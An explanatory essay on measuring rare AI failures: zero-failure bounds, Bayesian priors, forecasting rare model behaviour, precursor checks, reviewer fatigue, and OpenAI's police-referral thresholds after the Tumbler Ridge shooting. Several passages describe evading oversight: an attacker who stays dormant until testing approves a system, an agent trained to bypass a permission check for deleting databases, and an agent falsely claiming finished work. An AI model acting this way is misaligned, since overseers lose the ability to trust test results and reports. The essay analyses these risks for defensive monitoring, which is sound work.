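Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen conversations and find no failure of a certain kind. If the true rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

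(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If reviewers find one failure, the 95% bound rises to 4.7/n.

If ten million reviews find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per million, which would still allow 30 failures a day on the hypothetical service. Those reviews would take about 250 working years. A more practical 100,000 reviews with no failures would still allow 3,000 a day.

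A detector can screen all the traffic instead. If reviewers read every flag and confirm no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(ns), where n is the number of conversations screened and s is the detector's sensitivity. If this happens over a day with 100 million conversations, the bound is 3.3 failures a day with a sensitivity of 90%, 30 with 10%, and 300 with 1%. But nobody knows the detector's sensitivity to a failure that has never been observed, since test conversations cover only the failures that someone has imagined.

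The bound also assumes that failures are independent. If they come in bursts of four, a day with no detected failures is consistent with an average rate of three bursts, or 12 failures, a day, even if the detector catches every failure.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI companies. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a computer runs for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect a single failure. To show by the rule of three that the computer is this reliable, they would have to test for three times as long and see no failures.

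Engineers can also fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement, but this can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from six programs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Testing improves reliability more slowly as it continues, because the frequent bugs show up first and the rare ones remain. In an example from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), nearly 12 times as much testing raised a military control system's average time to failure less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

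Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system with the same required reliability receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can expect a failure within 16 days of testing. AI models partly fit this exception because operators can run many copies at once. If a test conversation takes a minute, 10,000 copies can produce 14.4 million a day.

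Someone still has to judge those conversations. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made much larger simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test setup is realistic and the program that judges the results is reliable. They also said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and that their earlier paper had not set a fixed number for it.

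One alternative is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be as reliable. Under British nuclear guidance, as described in the 1993 paper, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed more protection, they had to provide it through separate safety mechanisms.

### What driverless mileage now supports

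*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a similar rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 deaths would be expected.

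Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since reached that mileage, reporting more than 270 million miles up to the end of June 2026. But according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The human rate of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. If this were the only death, the upper bound would be 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, and Waymo would need about 435 million miles to bring the bound down to the human rate.

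Measuring more common outcomes takes far less driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same cities. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) reports 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference too large to be chance.

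Some of the difference between Waymo's crash record and human drivers' may come from where the cars drove, as well as from chance. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

### How prior beliefs change the answer

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate that expresses what someone believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini use a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose average is a/b. After n clean conversations, the parameters become a and b + n, and the chance that the next m conversations are also clean is

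((b + n) / (b + n + m))^a

A flat prior treats all rates as equally plausible. It sets a to 1 and b to 0, so the formula reduces to n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n. An operator who has reviewed ten million conversations without finding a failure should therefore expect an even chance of a failure in the next ten million, which the hypothetical service handles in less than two and a half hours.

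Other priors give very different answers from the same ten million clean reviews:

| Belief before the reviews | 95% upper bound before, failures per day | 95% upper bound after |
|---|---|---|
| No information (a = 1, b = 0) | none | 30 |
| About 1 per million (a = 10, b = 10 million) | 157 | 79 |
| About 1 per billion (a = 1, b = 1 billion) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The reassuring figure in the last row comes from the prior, since the reviews changed almost nothing. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example. Someone who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours must essentially have believed it before the testing began.

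Clean data is still useful as evidence against high failure rates. Suppose an operator is 99% sure that the rate is 1 per billion but allows a 1% chance that it is 1 per million. The operator should expect 1.1 failures a day, 1.0 of which comes from the 1% chance of the higher rate. Ten million clean reviews would nearly rule out that higher rate, because it has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing them. They would barely help to distinguish 1 per billion from 1 per 100 million, since the chance of a clean result is 99% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one.

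A strong prior needs its own evidence. An operator might cite ten earlier models that never had the failure. Starting from no opinion about the development process, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after all n earlier products have succeeded. For ten models this is 92%, and even that assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that the operator knows the old ones were free of the failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge. The operator should at least publish the prior and show how the answer changes with a more pessimistic one.

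### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet

The rule of three applies to a failure that someone has already defined. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the total share of failures that belong to kinds not yet seen.

Suppose reviewers have sorted 2,000 failures by kind, and 12 of them are the only examples of their kind. If the reviewers set aside each failure in turn and look for its kind among the other 1,999, they will find no match exactly 12 times. A new failure should therefore have about a 12/2,000, or 0.6%, chance of being of a new kind, with a standard error of roughly 0.2 percentage points.

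With 100 failures a day, the service would have a failure of a new kind about every 40 hours. A single kind is very unlikely to account for the whole 0.6%, because it would normally have appeared about 12 times already. By the rule of three, any one unseen kind probably makes up less than 0.15% of failures, so the 0.6% probably includes at least about four rare kinds, and there could be thousands.

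The estimate depends on how reviewers define a kind of failure. If they split "wrong dose" by drug, more kinds will have only one example and the estimate will rise. Bursts lower the estimate, because a trick that one user repeats four times no longer counts as a kind seen once. Reviewers can avoid this by counting each burst as one failure. The estimate also leaves out kinds that the detector never flags, because reviewers never see examples of them.

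The largest gap in the calculation is that it ignores severity, so the unseen 0.6% of failures could be odd spelling mistakes or lethal advice. If they were on average 1,000 times as harmful as the known failures, they would cause about six times as much harm as all the known failures together.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A test with no failures is more informative if the tester also measures how close each answer came to a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000, it will probably pass a single test, but the request's elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000.

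The researchers then forecast how high the largest of these probabilities will be among many more queries. The steps are:

1. Take m test queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the score expected from the riskiest of n queries, and convert it back into a probability.

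The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores behave this way.

Here is an invented example, simplified to a line through two points:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
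|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | forecast |

On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the riskiest query's failure probability by two-thirds. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no failure, but the riskiest of a million queries would cause one about once in 15 attempts.

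A service can also fail when no single query is especially risky. If it receives 100,000 queries and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too.

Tests of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries per substance. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a query produces a harmful answer, among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which can be calculated without sampling thousands of answers.

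The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was still about a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large.

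Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term for the substance, and were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The researchers also tested whether different system prompts made a model choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying actions in multiple-choice questions. Where no prompt in the sample had made the model prefer the bad option, the forecast of the highest probability was again off by a factor of about 1.5. The researchers caution that these choices may not match the model's behaviour in open-ended tasks.

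Jones and colleagues name several ways the method can fail. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so chance variation in a few queries can change its slope, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the scores follow a straight line. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They expect the method to work for larger factors, but going from 1,000 test queries to the hypothetical service's 100 million daily conversations is a factor of 100,000. Test and deployment queries also came from the same source in every experiment, whereas real users bring new tasks and attackers change their queries after a refusal.

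The method also requires the behaviour to be defined, so it cannot forecast the unseen kinds that the Good-Turing estimate covers. For known dangers, Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a live measure of how close the model is to a failure. An operator could then act before the first failure.

### Precursors and near misses

A high elicitation probability is one example of a *precursor*, an event or condition that can lead to a failure and is common enough to measure. A near miss is a precursor that came close to causing harm. For failures that always begin with the same precursor,

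failure rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor leads to failure

Suppose agents on the hypothetical service try to delete a customer's database without permission 50 times a day, and a permission check has blocked every attempt so far. Engineers run 10,000 simulated attempts against the check, and 10 get through, a rate of 0.001. The expected failure rate is then 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a day, or one deletion every 20 days. From ten days without a deletion alone, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of 3/10 = 0.3 a day.

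The estimate is accurate only if the 0.001 is. If real attempts are better disguised than the simulated ones, the check will miss more of them. If agents can delete databases by a route that never reaches the check, those failures have no recorded precursor.

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards is riskier still. Three safeguards that each miss 1% of attempts would together miss one in a million if their misses were independent, but one in 100 if they all missed the same difficult 1%. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in software that different teams wrote independently. Such programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so running several together improved reliability much less than independence would imply.

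The ratio of minor to severe failures measured on one system may not hold for another. US roads have about 70 reported injuries for every death, but using that ratio to predict a driverless fleet's deaths from its injuries could give a number that is too high or too low. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Since a smaller share of its injury crashes are serious, the human ratio may overestimate its deaths. The ratio would underestimate deaths if driverless cars had a new type of failure that caused serious crashes but few minor ones. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of serious crashes.

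A precursor can also stop predicting the failure when developers try to reduce the precursor itself. If they train an agent until the permission check stops blocking it, the agent may have stopped trying to delete databases, or it may have learned to delete them in ways the check does not recognise. A falling count of near misses is evidence that the risk has fallen only if someone has tested the check against new kinds of attempt.

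### Changing systems and adaptive attackers

All these estimates assume that future conversations will resemble past ones. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends Kalra and Paddock's argument but points out that it assumes neither the car nor the way it is driven changes. Waymo's service does change. In May 2026, for example, the company paused freeway trips in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

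If the old version of an AI model had a billion conversations without an observed failure, that shows it rarely failed, but it is evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two are similar. Even a repair weakens the evidence, because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a fix can introduce a new fault. They see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time without such a failure. Resetting the baseline after an update therefore also resets the count of failure-free conversations.

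Attackers are a harder problem because they look for failures deliberately. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may be absent from a billion ordinary conversations and then appear thousands of times in the week after someone publishes it. The rule of three would have correctly bounded the failure rate in the earlier traffic, but that bound would have been useless for predicting the rate that week.

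Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves how little a finite test can guarantee against an attacker who waits. The attacker can interfere with the system, for example by altering the results its tools return, but does nothing until the system has passed. The tester sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so no statistical test can tell the difference. If approval is permanent and comes after S of n trials, the expected number of failures afterwards is

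v · E[max(0, n − S)]

where v is the chance of a failure in each trial once the attack begins. With v = 0.9 and approval after 40 of 100 trials, the attacker causes 54 failures on average.

A stricter test that needs 80 trials would reduce the expected number to 18, but only because fewer trials remain. If approval always permits another 60 trials, the expected number is 54 with either test. This can work even if the model isn't deceptive, because the attacker can be an outsider.

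Singh also tried such attacks in simulations. In 34 of 36 episodes after approval, two collaborating robots received commands that would have brought them closer together than a set limit. In a banking task for AI agents, the attack caused about two additional security violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29). The attacker did not need to know when the test had ended. A language model given only unreliable hints estimated the probability that the test was over at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards.

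The solution is to keep observing and to make approval revocable. Singh's monitor splits its bets among several increased failure rates, like the mixtures used in sequential tests, and permanently withdraws permission once the evidence of an increase is strong enough. The number of failures above the reference rate can then grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of trials. Against an attacker who could see the monitor's rule and current reading, live monitoring reduced violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, but it also stopped the agents from carrying out some of those tasks.

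## Setting thresholds by cost and review capacity

Where to set the threshold for flags depends on what the operator does with a flag. The simplest response is for someone to read the conversation. Let p be the probability that it contains a failure, H the harm that a review would avert if it does, and c the cost of the review. Reading it is worthwhile when

p · H > c, or p > c/H

If a review costs $5 and averts $50,000 of harm on average when the conversation contains a failure, people should read every conversation with a probability of failure above 1 in 10,000. The harm averted is usually less than the harm a failure does. For example, if a failure does $500,000 of damage and a review prevents it one time in ten, the review averts $50,000 on average.

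By this rule, a detector can be worth using even when nearly all its flags are false. On the hypothetical service, the detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate produces about 100,000 flags a day, 90 of them correct. Reading them all would cost $500,000 and prevent $4.5 million of harm.

The average failure rate among flags can hide wasted reviews, though. The stratified sample described earlier had a group of one million unflagged conversations with fairly high scores, eight of them failures. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold to flag half of this group, including four of the failures. Reviewers would still find one failure in every 6,400 flags overall, which seems good enough, but the extra reviews would cost $2.5 million and avert only $200,000 in losses. The operator should therefore check whether the conversations just above the threshold are worth reviewing. This requires turning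 scores into probabilities, since a score of 0.9 rarely means a 90% chance of failure. The operator can have people read a sample from each range of scores and calculate the share that are failures.

### Blocking users and calling the police

A review costs about the same whether or not the flag is correct. Blocking a user or calling the police does most of its damage when the flag is false. If acting on a real case averts harm B, and acting on a false one causes harm C, the operator should act when

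p · B > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (B + C)

Here are invented figures for a user who may be planning violence. The harm averted is what each step adds to the milder ones.

| Step | Harm averted if the risk is real | Cost if it is not | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | $50,000 | $5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Block the user | $50,000 | $500 | 1% |
| Call the police | $100,000 | $50,000 | 33% |

The three steps cannot all use the same threshold. A score high enough to justify a review is far too low to justify a police visit. The review provides the further evidence needed to decide on a visit. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation may conclude that it is a crime novel, or that there is an even chance of a real plan.

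OpenAI investigates a limited subset of flagged cases in more depth, using structured criteria, and notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It also has options between a ban and a police report. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat that shows a fixation on violence. Mistakenly alerting a parent or ending a chat does less damage than a mistaken police visit, so the operator can take these steps when the probability of a real threat is lower.

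The dollar figures are open to dispute. If the loss of privacy from having a stranger read a conversation is valued at $20, a review costs $25 and the threshold rises to 1 in 2,000. If it is valued at $50, the threshold rises to 1 in 900, and reading the 100,000 daily flags is no longer worthwhile. The threshold also depends on whether the company counts only its own losses or everybody's. The company pays the reviewers and loses the blocked customer, but it is the wrongly suspected user who is visited by the police and the victim who is harmed by a missed attack. If the company published its assumed figures, outsiders could at least see which ones they reject.

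The same reasoning applies to the earlier choice between alarm levels of 115, 125 and 135 for a service with 100 failures a day. Suppose that once a year the rate rises to 120 a day, and that each extra failure costs $50,000. The cheapest level is 115 if a false alarm costs $5,000 in engineers' time, and 135 if a false alarm leads the operator to suspend a feature at a cost of $5 million.

### When there are more flags than reviewers can read

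So far the operator could buy as many reviews as it wanted. Suppose instead that its staff can complete at most 1,200 a day, which is 60 hours of reading at three minutes each. The stricter detector, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, produces 1,090 flags a day, so staff could review 110 more. If the false-positive rate rises to 1.21 in 100,000, the detector produces 1,300 flags a day and the backlog grows by 100 a day, reaching 1,400 after two weeks. If the rate then returns to 1 in 100,000, staff need another 13 days to clear the backlog with the 110 spare reviews a day.

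The operator can raise the threshold until reviewers can read every flagged conversation. Suppose the conversations just above that threshold each have a 1 in 500 chance of being failures. Reading one more like them would cost $5 and prevent an average of $100 in losses, so the operator should hire more reviewers and lower the threshold rather than leave it where current capacity put it.

Delays become long even before the work exceeds capacity, because flags arrive unevenly. If one reviewer handles urgent flags that arrive at random and take three minutes on average, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 12 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. At 95% the wait is 57 minutes, and at 99% it is about five hours, so a team that handles emergencies needs enough staff to leave some idle time.

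The order of the queue matters too. Consider three invented flags:

| Flag | Chance that it is correct | Expected harm averted by a review today | By a review tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent falsely claims to have finished its work | 50% | $100 | $90 |
| An answer may contain weapon instructions | 10% | $10,000 | $9,500 |
| A user may attack someone this evening | 2% | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Sorting by probability puts the false claim first, and sorting by expected harm puts the weapon instructions first. But if reviewers will reach all three by tomorrow, they should start with the possible attack, because a day's delay loses $3,000 there and at most $500 on either of the others. If they can read only one, they should read the weapon instructions.

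If reviewers work through a single queue in order of arrival, urgent flags wait behind less urgent ones. After a month at 1,300 flags a day, the backlog is 3,000 and a new flag waits two and a half days. If each day of waiting halves the harm that a review can avert, only 18% is left by then. The $50,000 falls to about $8,800, and reviews that would have been worthwhile on the first day no longer are. A separate queue for urgent flags avoids this if the detector can identify them.

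### How false alarms affect the people who check them

These calculations assume that reviewers read the thousandth flag as carefully as the first. Hospital researchers have studied this problem as *alarm fatigue*, with bedside monitor alarms in place of flags. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues published a count of every monitor alarm in five intensive care units over 31 days. They recorded about 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false.

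A high number of alarms does not prove that staff respond worse. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues tested this directly in 2015 by filming 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. No action was needed for 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Nurses may also have been busier when there were more alarms, so the study cannot separate fatigue from workload.

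In laboratory experiments, people have missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that this difference almost disappeared if people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. In 2009, however, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that people searching simulated luggage X-rays still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

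Studies of radiologists also report different results. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of a clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, while others who read the same images as a set missed 12%. Gur and colleagues (2003) had 14 readers examine chest images and varied the share with an abnormality between 2% and 28%. They found no significant effect on the area under the ROC curve. The two results may be compatible, because readers who grow reluctant to report anything will miss more, but the area does not change if they still rank the images equally well.

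Bliss and colleagues reported in 1995 that most people in a laboratory study responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If 25% were true, they responded to about a quarter. Air traffic controllers seem to do better. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 warnings of possible collisions, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. They could see the aircraft on their screens and had often acted before the warning came. A reviewer of AI conversations has no such separate source of information and probably responds more like the people in the laboratory study.

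Reviewer fatigue can also make the AI system appear to improve. If reviewers go from recognising 93% of real failures to 70%, confirmed failures fall from 84 a day to 63. Operators can measure the recognition rate by mixing known failures into the queue, as airports do with images of fake weapons. Adding 100 a day to the 1,090 flags would also raise the share of failures in the queue from 8% to 16%, which may keep reviewers more alert, but it would use nearly all of the 110 spare reviews.

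### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to her but had not told the police.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. She wrote that OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required.

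Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes about a dozen employees examining messages in which the user had described gun violence over several days. Some of these reviewers thought the police should know, others doubted that the case met the standard, and OpenAI's leaders decided not to report it. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that lawsuits allege the company's global affairs team overruled advice to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in the same court, and no court has tested the claims in these lawsuits.

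In every version of events, the detector flagged the account and people read the messages. A lower threshold for flags would have changed nothing at that point, because the decision depended on the threshold for referral. OpenAI has since made the referral threshold more flexible, so a user no longer has to mention a target, means and timing. O'Leary states that the company would refer the same account today.

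After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed. O'Leary promised to improve that system and to reassess the thresholds of the violence detectors periodically. Reassessing the thresholds would matter for users whom the detectors never flag.

This case alone does not show that the threshold was too high. Any threshold short of reporting everyone will miss some attackers, and the reviewers in June 2025 could not see the outcome. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, also relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes a teenager in Texas who spent hours acting out a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him either, and its employees know of no violence by him since. The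 same threshold seems about right if his is the only case considered.

Whether an operator should call the police about an alarming account depends on how many accounts looked equally alarming and what their users went on to do. Suppose there are 1,000 such accounts for every attack, an attack does $100 million of harm, and a mistaken police visit costs $50,000. If a visit would stop one attack in ten, calling is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 200. The chance here is 1 in 1,000, so the operator should not call. If a visit would stop half of attacks, the threshold falls to about 1 in 1,000, and the expected benefit of calling roughly equals the cost. Nobody has published how many equally alarming accounts there are for each attack, and the chance that a visit would stop an attack is just as uncertain.

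Police in Tumbler Ridge had already been to the shooter's home several times and had once temporarily removed firearms, according to Financial Express. A report might have added little, or it might have made the earlier incidents look urgent. In Britain, referrals failed to stop the man who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024. He had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's counter-terrorism programme, and police had answered five calls to his home. In the Home Office's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026), the Home Secretary told Parliament that officials had considered each referral separately when they should have seen a growing risk.

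OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is subject to hindsight bias, like any judgement made after the outcome is known. A better test would be to give reviewers who don't know the outcomes a mixture of old cases, including this one, and count how many they would refer under the new criteria. A review of previously flagged accounts could supply the cases. *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) lists such a review among the commitments that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made to Canadian officials.

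### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or slightly more than two a day. Before the shooting, the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint. If both figures cover the same kind of referral, the rate has risen at least 25-fold.

The increase alone cannot show whether the new threshold is better. It could come from the looser criteria, more sensitive detectors, more users, more people planning violence, or the review of old accounts. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the announcement omitted the countries and agencies involved, the number of threats against specific people, the number of arrests or charges, a figure for any earlier quarter, and the number of users and conversations behind the referrals.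 To judge the threshold, outsiders would also need the number of cases that reviewers considered but did not refer, the outcomes for a sample of these and of the referred cases, and how long each case waited.

OpenAI says that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is true, but if it is false, the referral did far more harm than an unnecessary visit would have. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. bzh.life's *Потенційний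 вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report that cites the German newspaper Bild, describes what appears to be the same case. A man told ChatGPT in detail how he would kidnap and kill his former girlfriend, and he received eight years' probation. OpenAI chose these two cases itself, so they don't show how the other 200 or so ended.

OpenAI already publishes regular counts of another kind of report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation between January and June 2026, about 700 a day. Those figures don't include error rates either. OpenAI has also promised safety reports every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to particular measures.

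### Should companies report more people to the police?

The best argument for a lower referral threshold is that the police can find out things a company's reviewer can't learn from the messages, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened someone before. A case with a 2% chance of being real, judged on the messages alone, might prove almost certainly real or almost certainly harmless after one database search. If the police make that search before they visit the user's home, a mistaken referral costs much less than $50,000, and the threshold should fall accordingly.

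British Columbia's premier, David Eby, considers it unacceptable for companies to decide on their own whether to report, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic. He wants the federal government to set a clear legal threshold that would also protect companies from privacy claims, paNOW reports.

Robert Diab argues the opposite in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*. Chatbots process huge amounts of violent fiction and angry talk, and their operators lack the personal and psychological context needed to tell which threats are real. Diab expects that a legal duty to report would lead companies to report too much, overwhelm the police and destroy users' trust. He thinks an independent commission to screen the cases would not solve this, because it would still depend on large-scale monitoring of private conversations. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor,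 finds the wish to hold someone responsible understandable but warns that making companies liable for reporting private chats creates risks of its own.

Police workload is a strong argument against reporting every flag. On the hypothetical service, doing so would send the police 1,000 false reports a day. If two officers spent two hours on each, the reports would occupy 500 officers full time. In Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), the law professor Emily Laidlaw calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable". LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that a YouTube executive told the Southport Inquiry the authorities would be "inundated" if the company passed on all the hate speech it removes. The inquiry's barrister asked the executive whether he was seriously suggesting that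 the police would not want such information.

This argument is weaker against a moderate change after human review. Ten times OpenAI's current number would be about 22 referrals a day across every country where people use ChatGPT, which police forces could probably handle. Whether they should depends on how many of the extra referrals would be false, which is one of the figures missing from OpenAI's announcement.

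The privacy argument applies at both thresholds. Even if no false flag reached the police, reviewers on the hypothetical service would read about 365,000 harmless conversations a year, disproportionately from people who write about violence because they are novelists, victims or frightened by their own thoughts. Mistaken referrals affect fewer people but harm each of them more. According to Mint, OpenAI cited the distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. If users learn that confiding in a chatbot can lead to a police visit, some of those at greatest risk will stop confiding, and counts of flags and referrals won't show how many people the detector misses as a result.

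Changing the law would also change the costs that companies weigh. British Columbia's claim relies on a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist's duty to warn, and Sharma points out that no court has yet applied that duty to an AI company. If courts made companies pay for attacks they failed to report, while a statute protected them from claims over mistaken reports, a company's cheapest policy would be to report almost everyone its reviewers had doubts about. A legal threshold would also need some penalty or audit for false referrals, so that companies still consider the harm to people they wrongly report.
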